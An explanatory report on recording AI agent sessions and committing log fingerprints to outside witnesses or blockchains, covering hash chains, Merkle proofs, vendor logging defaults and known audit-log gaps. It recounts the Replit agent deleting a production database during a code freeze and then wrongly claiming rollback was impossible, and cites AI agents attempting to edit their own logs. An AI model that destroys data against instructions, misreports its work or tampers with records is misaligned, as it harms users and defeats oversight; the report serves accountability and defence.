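# Audit logs of AI agent sessions and their commitment to a blockchain

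## What a session record contains and what it is for

An audit log of an AI agent session is a stored record of the instructions the agent received during one task, the tools it used, the results they returned, and the approvals people gave. Committing such a log to a blockchain means publishing a short fingerprint of it on a public ledger that no single company controls. Anyone who later receives a copy of the log can compute the fingerprint again and check whether it matches the published one. Cloud providers and the bodies that issue website certificates have for years kept tamper-evident logs, which let a reader detect later changes but do not prevent them. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner argue in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) that AI agents now take the kind of consequential and disputable actions that only people and cloud services used to take.

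### Agents, tool calls and sessions

An agent here is an AI model, usually a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools. A tool call is a structured request, typically a command name and its arguments, to do something such as query a database, fetch a web page or pay an invoice. The model produces the request, ordinary software executes it, and the result goes back into the model's input so that it can produce the next call. Engineers call the software that runs this loop a harness or framework. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and normally holds its records. A session is one run of the loop, from the first instruction to the last output, and can include thousands of calls over several days.

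Published lists of what to record overlap a good deal. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for testing agents, stores the model's identity, the user's request, the prompt that the model actually received, the tools it selected with their arguments and responses, changes in the environment, and the final answer. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a guide for heads of corporate security, adds user and agent IDs, timestamps, and whether each action succeeded. Bindschaedler and colleagues bind eight fields into every entry:

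- the action that the model proposed
- the policy checks on it
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- what changed as a result
- the documents and earlier outputs that fed into it
- the versions of the code
- where another agent delegated the work, which agent asked

Storing both the proposed and the executed action lets a reader catch cases in which a person approved one action and the software ran another.

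There is less agreement about whether to log the model's reasoning, the text it generates before acting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log it, including rejected plans. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between providers and model versions, raises privacy and intellectual-property problems, and may fall under a contractual ban on logging. The omission probably matters little for establishing what happened, but it matters more to an engineer who wants to know why the agent went wrong.

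Most operators already keep some record of this kind for debugging. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that debugging tools are built for a single party that both writes and reads the log, and for a log that stays editable. An audit trail, by contrast, is a session record that someone other than its author can use to check what happened, perhaps months later and perhaps in a dispute with the author. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) adds that it should link technical events to governance records such as approvals and waivers, so that an organisation can reconstruct "what changed, when, and who authorized it".

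A log that is good enough for a developer may leave out details that an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows a call to a database but not the query or the returned data. That may be enough for a developer who is counting calls, but it is useless to someone who needs to know what the agent read. In another of the paper's examples, an agent queries customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both steps but omits a first email that a policy check blocked, a retry with altered content, and a person's approval of the retry. Without those entries, an auditor cannot tell whether the email was ordinary or a way around the policy.

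### Four uses

People use a session record to answer four main questions: what happened and in what order, which agent or person caused it, what a third party can establish when two organisations disagree about an action, and whether the agent kept to a given rule.

A deletion at the coding service Replit in July 2025 shows how hard it is to establish what happened and why without a proper record. Replit's agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an app and posting about his progress. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that on 18 July he found that the agent had deleted his live production database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, and says that it happened during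 a code freeze, when Lemkin had forbidden any changes.

Hackaday (2025) attributes the damage to a database push command, but the public evidence consisted largely of chat screenshots. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reproduces the exchange in which Lemkin asked whether the agent had deleted the database without permission, and the model generated a yes, an explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and, on request, a severity score of 95 out of 100. A language model will produce a plausible explanation like this whether or not it matches the event. The agent's messages also stated that a rollback was impossible and that every version of the database was gone, which was easy to check and wrong. On 19 July Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked, and he later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's word. By then the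 error had spread to Hackaday, which reported that Replit had no rollback feature and that everything was lost, and to an AI-generated entry in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which lists "permanent data loss".

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, but the sequence of events is less certain. The Stack notes that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the whole course of events. It is also unclear when he gave the agent his eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr attaches them to the code freeze, while The Register quotes Lemkin on them straight after describing a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created. A session record would show when he gave each warning, followed by the deletion command, its target, and any approval.

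Attribution is harder still. The agent issued the command, but SaaStr concedes that development and live data shared one database, which its team had not expected. TechTarget reports that Masad said the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation. The Stack was inclined to blame Lemkin for not reading the manual, which described the rollback function. Nian and colleagues treat responsibility as a chain that runs from user to agent to skill (an add-on that the agent loads) to tool to outside service. If a log shows only the last link, blame will fall on whatever executed the command. Attribution becomes more difficult when one agent hands work to another, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging each such request with both agents' identities, the parent task, the permissions in force and the outcome.

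Replit also hosted the agent, the database and the saved checkpoints, so it held any full record. According to the documentation quoted in The Stack, a rollback reverts the AI conversation along with the data. The rollback that restored Lemkin's records could therefore have removed part of the evidence, unless Replit kept a separate copy.

Disputes between organisations raise the same difficulty with higher stakes, because neither side has reason to accept the other's log. Suppose firm A's purchasing agent orders forty chairs from firm B, and the session leaves eight entries in firm A's log.

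| Entry | Event | What the entry holds | Who outside firm A could also have a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction | An employee's request for the chairs | Nobody |
| 2 | Catalogue lookup | The query to firm B's catalogue and the price returned | Firm B |
| 3 | Policy check | The price against firm A's spending limit; result: approval needed | Nobody |
| 4 | Human approval | A manager's name, answer and time | Nobody |
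| 5 | Order | The order message to firm B | Firm B |
| 6 | Confirmation | Firm B's acceptance | Firm B |
| 7 | Payment | Amount, account and reference | The bank and firm B |
| 8 | Summary | The agent's closing report to the employee | Nobody |

Three weeks later, firm A wants its money back and claims that no manager approved the purchase. Firm B points to a line in the order message stating that one did. Both firms can prove the order and the payment from their own files. They dispute only the approval, and only firm A has a record of it. The line in the order message does not help much, since firm A's agent wrote it.

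Even if entry 4 is intact, it might prove less than firm B hopes. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a firm states that a person approves every external email. The firm's agent emails a document to a press address after a confirmation in the chat window. The agent's log records the confirmation and the mail gateway's log records the delivery, but the firm's authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions, has no grant for that recipient and that file. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the firm's policy, because the confirmation shows only that an interface registered an event under somebody's account. Entry 4 is therefore good evidence of approval only if it links an identified manager to this supplier and this amount.

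Regulators care most about using session records to show that a rule was followed. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. According to Zhao, this requirement is now due to start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and the filtering of job applications, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the products that Annex I covers. Article 12 does not say which records would prove any particular claim. Zhao proposes fixing the rule, the period, the required records and their writers before anyone looks at the evidence, and then allowing three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable.

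A single proven purchase above the limit without approval contradicts firm A's claim that a manager approves every purchase above the limit. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that the log includes every purchase and that a manager approved each one above the limit. If the log has no field for the amount, the auditor cannot use it to determine whether the claim is true, however many entries it has. Nian and colleagues prove this in general form for any field that a rule depends on.

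### Who might falsify a record

The operator has the most obvious motive to alter the log, because after an incident the log may be evidence against it, and it often holds the only copy. Courts and auditors regularly weigh imperfect records, so a developer who is building a signing tool for agents overstates the problem in Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) by saying that a log has zero evidentiary value if its holder could have altered it silently. But the claim describes firm B's position well enough.

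An agent that can run commands on the machine that stores the log can edit the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites attempts by OpenAI's agents to do so in the 2026 Hugging Face incident. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, an intruder who takes over the machine could edit, delete or reorder existing entries, or show different versions of one log to different people, which specialists call equivocation. The hosting company can do all of this too, because it controls the disks, and at Replit the host was also the operator.

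### Integrity, completeness and capture authenticity

A record can fail in three separate ways, and a safeguard against one of them may do nothing about the others.

Integrity means that nobody has altered, removed or reordered an entry since the software wrote it. If firm A deletes entry 4 when the dispute starts, the record loses its integrity. Nian and colleagues grade protection on a scale from none, through append-only storage and linked hashes, to digital signatures. They found that only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

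Completeness means that every action the agent took appears in the record. Suppose the agent placed a second order through a browser window that the recorder did not cover. Every existing entry would pass an integrity check, but the second order would be missing. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system, which protects the events that reach the recorder. Sellers are sometimes less careful. In Help Net Security's *Asqav* (2026), the creator of a signing toolkit of that name says that verification fails if someone "tries to omit" an entry. At best, this is true of entries the toolkit has already signed, because an action that never reached it leaves no detectable gap.

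Capture authenticity, a term from Brömme, means that an entry matched what really happened when it was written. Firm A's software might log an approval when the manager had only closed a pop-up window. In Brömme's example, a compromised logging system could suppress a real message and commit a harmless substitute. The false entry would then pass every later integrity check. Zhao notes that financial auditing standards make a similar distinction between occurrence (the recorded events took place) and completeness (the books contain every event). Capture authenticity is hard to establish for agents because the evidence tends to have a single author. In all sixteen agent frameworks covered by *Hearsay* (2026), the harness is the only writer of the record.

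### Hashes, signatures, timestamps and blockchains

A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed public procedure computes from any piece of data. SHA-256, a common choice, turns one line or a million lines into 32 bytes. Changing a single character gives a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. If firm A gives firm B the hash of entry 4 on the day of the order, it binds itself to that entry without revealing it, which is called a commitment. Designers also use hashes to link each entry to the one before it (a hash chain) or to represent a whole batch (a Merkle root). A hash depends on the exact bytes, not their meaning, so the same approval with its fields in another order has a different hash. This is why Brömme and Bindschaedler et al. both insist on a fixed format for writing down events before hashing them.

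The holder of a secret key can use it to put a digital signature on data, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Asqav signs each agent action this way, using a method intended to withstand quantum computers. A valid signature on entry 4 proves which key signed it, but not who used the key. If the key is stored on firm A's server, firm A can rewrite the entry and sign it again. A signature on the supplier and the amount, made with a key on the manager's own device, is much better evidence.

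A trusted timestamp is a signed statement by an outside service that it received a given hash at a given time. The service doesn't need to see the data itself. RFC 3161, an internet standard, defines the format. The timestamp shows that entry 4 existed by that time, though it may be older. It doesn't show that this is the only version of the entry. Firm A could get timestamps for two versions on the same afternoon, one recording an approval and the other a refusal, and later present whichever it preferred.

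A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep in matching copies. Under shared rules, they add entries in batches called blocks, each containing the hash of the one before. Anyone can read the ledger or pay a fee to write to it. Rewriting an old block would require control of a large part of the network, so a hash on the ledger survives even if firm A goes out of business. Anchoring means placing a commitment out of the operator's reach in this way. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each anchor holds a 32-byte value and a pointer to the previous anchor but no log content, so someone must still keep the log and be willing to hand it over.

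### Five views

Proposals for handling session records differ mainly in whom the reader has to trust. The least demanding view is that the operator's own logs are enough. This view is more often assumed in the design of common monitoring tools than argued for, though Bindschaedler and colleagues accept it for internal audits if the logs are hash-chained and kept in storage that prevents overwriting.

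Others want an outside witness, a party beyond the operator's control that stores the log's latest hash and number of entries. Brian Kuan, who developed the recorder described in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026), is one of them, and he plans to earn money from a witness service. Zhao also wants another party to hold a checkpoint, and wants a second record that the agent does not write.

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose putting the fingerprint on a public blockchain when the parties have not agreed in advance on a neutral third party, as may well be the case for firms A and B. Brömme also uses a blockchain, but accepts that timestamping services or other public logs could serve a similar purpose.

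One view, based on privacy, is that records should be few, short-lived and optional. The main reason comes from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, which notes that a complete log may contain personal data and access credentials, making it an attractive target. However, the paper calls for a balance and does not say that logging should be optional. Brömme also agrees only in part, and would choose which events to anchor according to their risk.

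The EU has made recording compulsory for high-risk AI systems. After losing its database, SaaStr wanted every AI action logged. Kuan told Help Net Security that insurers are starting to ask about tamper-evident logs, and that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, already requires them.

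## The view that the operator's own logs are enough

The argument for ordinary logging is that the log's readers are usually the operator's own staff, such as an engineer who wants to know why an agent failed or a security team looking for misuse. They have nothing to gain from altering the log. They need the right fields and a quick way to search them, and a hash chain provides neither.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from advocates of blockchain anchoring. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in synthetic agent logs and tried to answer the same investigative questions with five versions of their recorder, each with one more layer than the last. A text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 entries, of which one was relevant. Once the log had structured fields, every result was relevant. That version had no hash chain, so the improvement did not come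 from cryptography. All five versions also held enough information to settle a staged dispute between two organisations. Anchoring made a difference only when a third party had to check the record without trusting either side. The researchers wrote the questions themselves and compared their system with plain logging rather than a mature product, so the benefit of structured fields is probably smaller in practice.

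Ordinary controls also stop most casual tampering. An operator can send the log to a separate account where the agent can add entries but not change them. It can go further with write-once storage, which blocks changes to a file, including deletion, until a set date. In the strict mode of Amazon's version, S3 Object Lock, even the account's most privileged user cannot delete a file early. TechTarget already advises ordinary corporate security departments to keep logs immutable where compliance is at stake and to make later additions only as attachments. But write-once storage, like a trusted timestamp, does not stop an operator from keeping two versions of a log.

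Falsifying a log also carries legal risk. Under section 1519 of title 18 of the US Code, anyone who falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. It would also be hard to do, because copies of the log spread to other systems. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists dozens of outside security products that can pull records of activity on Claude, the company's AI model. Someone at firm A who wanted to remove the manager's approval of the chairs might have to find several copies and persuade several colleagues.

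In many failures, nobody disputes what happened. Replit and its customer, for example, agreed that the agent had deleted the database. Outsiders had no full log to read, and a tamper-evident log would not have helped them if Replit had kept it private.

### What vendors record by default

An operator that rents its agent from a vendor often relies on the vendor's records. One such record is Anthropic's audit log, which covers events such as sign-ins, file uploads and the creation or deletion of a chat. According to Anthropic's *Access audit logs*, an export gives each chat's identifier but not its title or text. The published list of events does not include an agent's tool calls, so the log might show that firm A's employee started a conversation without showing anything about the chairs. Only Enterprise plan customers get this log, and their owners (senior administrators) can export the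 past 180 days.

Session transcripts are much closer to an audit trail. Enterprise customers can download them with their own software through the Compliance API. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* describes them as the sequence of prompts, responses, tool calls and results, and covers Claude Code, a programming agent, and Cowork, an agent for office tasks. Anthropic records each request on its own servers as it reaches the model, even when the agent runs on an employee's laptop. The transcript therefore shows what went to and from the model, "not what occurred on the device". If the agent starts a script that deletes a folder, the deletion appears only if a tool call or its result mentions it.

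The transcripts also omit information an auditor might want. They never include the model's reasoning or the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's request). Placeholders replace images, and each tool input or result is cut off at 10,000 bytes unless the reader asks for more, up to about a megabyte.

Anthropic does address one part of capture authenticity, though. An agent's software normally resends the conversation so far with each new request, so altered software could insert a reply that the model never gave. If Anthropic cannot match a resent reply to one it captured, it labels the reply "client_asserted" and treats its authorship as unverified.

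Customers have to switch much of this on. Anthropic captures sessions on employees' machines only while the Compliance API is enabled, and the customer's primary owner decides whether to enable it. *Visibility*, an Anthropic lesson for administrators, warns that nobody can later fill the gaps left while it is off. It also says that "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control", which fairly summarizes the case for putting effort into review before cryptography.

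The API lets customers read these transcripts but not edit or delete them, which makes them better evidence than a file on firm A's own server. Firm A would still have some control over them. If it shortened its retention period, the API would immediately stop returning local sessions older than the new limit, and if it encrypted the transcripts with its own key, it could make them unreadable by disabling that key.

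Developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models get less detailed logs. Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* (2026) announced audit logs for these customers in March, covering user activity and configuration changes but not prompts or model responses. The operator therefore has to build its own session record. Claude Code sessions that run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry are also missing from the transcripts.

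Operators often collect their own records with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the events, measurements and traces that software emits as it runs. A trace breaks a task into timed steps and links each step to the one that started it, which suits an agent's chain of tool calls. Tools such as LangSmith and Langfuse display prompts and tool calls as traces. Claude Code and Cowork can export OpenTelemetry data to a collector the customer runs. By default, Claude Code sends operational data without the prompts, and current versions of Cowork leave out prompts, responses and tool inputs.

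The exported telemetry events listed in Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* include whether a person or the software approved each action, which would matter to firms A and B. Anthropic does not list approvals among the contents of a transcript. If firm A's purchasing agent ran on Cowork, the approval would probably be in the telemetry, which firm A stores and can edit, and not in the copy Anthropic holds.

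Microsoft's customers have less to switch on. When auditing is enabled, Microsoft's compliance product, Purview, logs the use of Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. According to Microsoft, each record lists the user, the time, the application and the files or emails that Copilot opened. It also flags suspected jailbreaks (attempts to get round the model's restrictions) and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in a document). The record identifies the prompt and response but does not contain their text. Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses* explains that copies of the text are kept for compliance in Exchange mailboxes, under separate retention rules.

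OpenAI has offered ChatGPT Enterprise customers a Compliance API since 2024. Microsoft Purview customers can also set a retention policy for ChatGPT Enterprise. Purview's audit log covers non-Microsoft AI apps only if the customer turns on pay-as-you-go billing, which charges by the number of records.

The defaults that Anthropic and Microsoft documented in 2026 are as follows.

| Record | What it holds by default | Is it on? | How long it lasts | Who can retrieve it |
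|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude audit log | Account and chat events, without text | Included in the Enterprise plan | Export covers 180 days | Owners |
| Claude transcripts, sessions on users' machines | Prompts, responses, tool calls and results | Only while the Compliance API is enabled | 6 years, or the customer's own period; 30 days at most under the US health-privacy setting | Holders of a compliance key |
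| Claude transcripts, Cowork sessions in the cloud | Prompts, responses, tool calls and results | Retrieval needs the Compliance API | No default period | Holders of a compliance key |
| Claude Code telemetry | Operational data, without prompts | Only once the customer sets it up | Customer decides | Whoever runs the collector |
| Cowork telemetry | Tool use, file access and approvals, without prompts or responses | Only once the customer sets it up | Customer decides | Whoever runs the collector |
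| Purview log for Copilot | User, time, app and files opened, without text | Yes, where auditing is enabled | 180 days, depending on licence | The customer's compliance administrators |
| Purview log for other companies' AI apps | User interactions with those apps | Only with pay-as-you-go billing | 180 days | The customer's compliance administrators |

A retention period of 180 days is enough for most debugging and for firm A's dispute, which began after three weeks, but it is short for a lawsuit. A customer that wants to keep Copilot's records longer has to arrange that before they expire.

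### CloudTrail's signed digest files

The fields that Anthropic returns with a transcript include no hash or signature, and neither do the common properties that Microsoft lists for a Copilot record. Anyone who receives an exported copy has to trust whoever exported it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers more protection with CloudTrail, a service that records the calls people and programs make to AWS, such as a command to delete a server. CloudTrail delivers its log files to storage that the customer controls, so the customer could alter them. To make that detectable, AWS issues signed digest files:

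1. CloudTrail computes a hash of each log file that it delivered during the past hour.
2. It writes a digest file with the names of those log files, their hashes, and the digital signature of the previous digest, as AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* sets out.
3. It signs the new digest with a private key that the customer does not have, and puts the signature in the metadata attached to the file.
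4. The customer or an auditor later runs a command called validate-logs, which checks the signatures with AWS's public key, recomputes the hashes of the log files and compares them with the digests.

Suppose an administrator at firm A wants to hide a command that CloudTrail recorded at 10:20. Editing the log file changes its hash, which then doesn't match the digest for that hour. Editing the digest as well invalidates AWS's signature, and the administrator cannot produce a new one. Deleting the digest is also detectable, because the next digest contains the deleted one's signature. According to AWS, its validation command detects changes to log files and digests, and the deletion of either or both.

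An auditor can check the logs without Amazon's command, because the algorithms are public and AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* describes how to write an independent checker. The digests make deletion detectable but do not prevent it, so AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* suggests also protecting the digests with MFA Delete, which requires a second login factor to permanently delete a file.

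AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* states that digests are on by default for new logs that customers create in the web console, but customers who use the command line have to request them. The validation command checks only log files listed in a digest, so if firm A had validation switched off for a week, the command could not check that week's files.

A provider can do little more than this to vouch for its own log. The log would be good evidence in a dispute between firms A and B, because neither can forge AWS's signature. It would be much weaker in a dispute with AWS, which holds the key and could sign a different history. Bindschaedler and colleagues make the same objection to any scheme in which the operator is a party to the dispute. One response is to use outside witnesses.

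CloudTrail also doesn't record the whole session. It can show that an agent's credentials were used to delete a server, but not the user's instruction or a manager's approval in a chat window. If an agent sends a deletion command straight to a database without calling an AWS service, CloudTrail might record nothing.

### Missing entries in Copilot and Cowork logs

Vendors' logs have had serious gaps, and the best-documented ones did not involve tampering. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that Copilot sometimes used a file's contents without the audit log showing that it had opened the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that a user could cause this deliberately, but it could also happen by chance. Korman noticed it while testing a product that relied on the log. He later learned that Michael Bargury of the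 security company Zenity had disclosed the problem a year earlier.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one step below "critical". Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* dates the fix to 17 August. The company did not assign a CVE, the public identifier security teams use to track known flaws. It first told Korman that customers did not need to act, and then that in such cases it assigned CVEs only to critical flaws. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to notify customers. An independent test in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) showed that the log now included the files Copilot had used.

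Microsoft's explanation makes sense for the software, since the fix reached everyone automatically, but less sense for the log. A customer that had relied on the log to show who had read a confidential file would need to know that entries might be missing, and no software update could restore them. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) mentions no reported harm, but this is weak reassurance because the accesses left no entry.

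A second gap affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in August 2025 four kinds of administrative action did not appear in the log, although Microsoft had documented that they would. These included changes to an agent's authentication and logging settings. Microsoft fixed all four by early October, but in November Datadog found that two were missing again. By March 2026 those two were still logged inconsistently, and Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem.

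Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026. It deliberately left Cowork activity out of its audit logs and disclosed the omission. A copy of Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* from 31 March states that the activity did not appear in audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports, and advises customers who need audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work. The agent's conversation history was stored on users' own computers. Customers could collect telemetry, but Anthropic warned that telemetry did not replace audit logging.

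This has largely changed for Enterprise customers. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* had announced transcripts for both products by August, at first as a beta, and the current help page, *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, confirms that the Compliance API captures Cowork sessions. Companies on the Team plan have Cowork on by default but cannot use the Compliance API to retrieve its transcripts, because Anthropic offers the API only to Enterprise and Claude Platform customers. Enterprise customers cannot recover local sessions that ended before capture began, which probably include most sessions from Cowork's first months.

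### Which gaps tamper evidence would have caught

Tamper evidence would not have revealed any of these three gaps, because the missing information never reached the log. CloudTrail's digests have the same limit, because AWS signs only the files that CloudTrail delivers. The Copilot Studio gap is particularly awkward because a person could have turned off an agent's conversation logging without leaving a record.

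Korman and Datadog found the missing entries by performing an action and then looking for it in the log. An operator can test its own agents the same way, and should repeat the test after updates because two of Datadog's events disappeared again after the fix. Comparing the log with a second record from another system would also help, but Copilot's design made that harder. Korman explains that when Copilot opens a file for a user, the log is meant to contain a Copilot entry instead of the usual file-access entry, so if the Copilot entry omitted the file, there was no ordinary access entry to compare it with. An investigator might still find the conversation in the user's mailbox, if the retention policy had preserved it.

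Tamper evidence would help with entries that were later removed, such as a deleted approval in firm A's log. It is harder to tell why a whole session is missing from Anthropic's transcripts, because Anthropic returns the same "not found" response whether the local session never existed, has passed its retention date, ran under zero-retention terms, or belongs to an organisation whose records the reader may not see. A numbered chain of sessions could distinguish a session that had been in the log from one that never was, but it would not show whether the removal was routine or suspicious.

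Microsoft keeps Copilot audit records for only 180 days by default, so most records from before the August 2025 fix have probably expired. An operator that kept them longer, even in write-once storage, would have no reason to suspect that some file accesses were missing unless its staff knew of Korman's findings.

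## The view that an outside witness must hold a fingerprint of the log

An operator that holds a whole log can rewrite it together with any check stored inside it. This is the main reason to want an outside witness. Brian Kuan, the developer of halo-record, told Help Net Security that a vendor who asks customers to trust its own logs "breaks the oldest rule in assurance", and that SOC 2, a common security report on service companies, requires an independent auditor for the same reason. A witness checks less than an auditor, who examines how a company works. The witness sees only an entry count and a hash, so it cannot tell whether the entries are true.

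### Chaining the eight entries

Firm A's log of the chair purchase had eight entries. The fourth was the manager's approval and the fifth was the order to firm B. To turn this log into a hash chain, the recorder hashes entry 1 and writes the result into entry 2. It then hashes entry 2, including that result, writes the new hash into entry 3, and continues to the end. If H is the hash function, eₙ is the content of entry n, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, the rule is:

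h₁ = H(e₁), and hₙ = H(eₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁) for every later entry.

The last hash, h₈, depends on all eight entries. Engineers call it the head of the chain.

Suppose firm A edits entry 4 to show that the manager refused. Entry 4 now has a different hash, but entry 5 still contains the old one, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch. Deleting or moving entry 4 also produces a mismatch.

But Firm A can repair the damage, because it holds the whole file and computing a hash needs no secret. It computes the new h₄, writes it into entry 5, and recomputes h₅ to h₈, which takes a fraction of a second. The forged file then passes every check. Firm B first sees the log three weeks after the order and has no older hash to compare it with. Cutting entries off the end is even easier, because the first six entries of a valid chain are themselves a valid chain.

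A hash chain without an outside witness still has some uses. It reveals disk damage, and it catches an agent or employee who edits a few lines without recomputing the later hashes. Anyone who has kept an old hash can also use it to check whether the earlier entries have changed, and an outside witness ensures that someone has kept one.

### What a witness stores

When the session ends, firm A sends the witness the entry count, 8, and the head, h₈. The message is about 40 bytes long and reveals nothing about chairs, prices or managers. If a dispute starts, firm A hands over the entries, and firm B recomputes the head and compares it with the witness's copy. Editing any entry changes the head. Firm B can use the count to check whether anyone has cut entries from the end and, if the log has grown since, to know how far to read before comparing.

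A witness protects only the entries that existed when it last received a hash. If firm A sends a hash at midnight, it can rewrite the day's entries until then. This hardly matters in the chair dispute, because firm A had no reason to hide the approval until weeks later. It matters more when an intruder wants to hide a command from a minute ago, so an operator worried about intruders should send hashes more often.

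These reports, or checkpoints, can also establish the sequence of events. If firm A sends the count 4 and h₄ to the witness before it places the order, it can later prove that the approval entry existed before the order went out. The simplest way to do this may be to put h₄ in the order message, which makes firm B the witness. PeerReview (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), a system for detecting faulty computers in a network, works similarly. Each computer attaches a signed hash of its log to the messages it sends. Firm B would then hold a commitment to entry 4 from before it shipped anything, so firm A could refuse to show the entry but could not replace it. Using the counterparty as the witness doesn't work for a session that has no counterparty, such as the one in which Replit's agent deleted a customer's database.

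Halo-record's documentation overstates what a witness can do. It says an operator can leave its own chain incomplete by deleting a bad day's records and resealing the chain, or by never writing a record at all, and it presents the witness as the remedy. A witness exposes the deletion if it received a hash after the recorder wrote that day's entries. But if the recorder never wrote an entry, the witness's count and hash will match the incomplete log.

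### Merkle trees and short proofs

A hash chain is awkward when firm B needs only one entry. To connect entry 4 to the head, firm B also has to process every later entry, including payment details in entry 7 that firm A may want to keep private. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, avoids this. The recorder builds it in layers:

1. It hashes each of the eight entries separately.
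2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. This gives one hash each for entries 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8.
3. It does the same with those four hashes, which gives one hash for entries 1–4 and one for entries 5–8.
4. It joins the last two and hashes them. The result is the Merkle root, which the witness stores in place of h₈.

To prove that entry 4 is in the log, firm A gives firm B the entry and the hashes of entry 3, the pair 1–2, and the group 5–8. Firm B hashes entry 4 and combines the result with the hash of entry 3 to get the hash of the pair 3–4. It combines that with the hash of the pair 1–2 to get the hash of the group 1–4, then combines this with the hash of the group 5–8 to get the root. If this root matches the witness's copy, entry 4 was in the log when the witness received that copy.

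With SHA-256, the three hashes take 96 bytes. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. According to Kuan, AI agents took roughly 17,600 actions in July's intrusion at Hugging Face. A proof for any one of those actions would need at most 15 hashes.

Firm B learns the hash of entry 3 but not its text, unless the text is predictable enough for firm B to guess and check against the hash. The proof shows that the approval is in the log, but not whether the manager withdrew it in a later entry, which could matter in a dispute. Firm B needs the rest of the log to rule out a withdrawal.

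A witness that receives a new root every hour also has to check that firm A has only added entries since the last one. Suppose it received the root of the first four entries just after the approval, and now receives the root of all eight. Firm A also sends the hash of the group 5–8. The witness joins its old root with this hash, and if the result equals the new root, the first four entries have not changed. Specialists call this a consistency proof. Most pairs of sizes need a few more hashes, such as four if the earlier root covered five entries, but the proof stays short even for a very large log. The witness can check it without seeing any entries.

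### How witnesses expose two versions of a log

Firm A could still keep two logs, one with an approval and one with a refusal, and send the roots of one to the first witness and the roots of the other to the second. Each witness would see a log that only grows, so neither could detect the equivocation alone. Firm A could later show firm B whichever version it prefers.

Two witnesses can detect whether firm A has shown them different versions of the log by comparing the roots they hold, which engineers call gossip. A log of eight entries has only one root, so two different roots for eight entries show that there are two versions. If one witness has a root for five entries and the other has a root for eight, they can ask firm A for a consistency proof, which it cannot produce if the versions differ anywhere in the first five entries.

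Without signatures, firm A could deny that it sent the second root. If it signed both roots, they prove the equivocation even to someone who trusts neither witness. Halo-record's chain uses no secret key, so anyone can check it without the vendor's help, but a head hash doesn't show who produced it.

The witnesses also need to know that their fingerprints are of the same log. If firm A registered its two versions under different names, the versions would look like unrelated logs. A log therefore needs a fixed identity, usually the operator's public key, and firm B needs to know which identity to ask about.

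### From newspaper notices to Certificate Transparency

These methods are much older than AI agents. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), by Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, describes a way to prove when a document existed without trusting the service that stamped it. The service builds part of each customer's timestamp into the next customer's, so it cannot backdate a document without contradicting timestamps that other customers already hold. Haber and Stornetta added Merkle trees in 1993 with Dave Bayer. From 1995 their company, Surety, published a hash every week in the *New York Times*. A newspaper makes a good witness because libraries keep copies that the company cannot edit.

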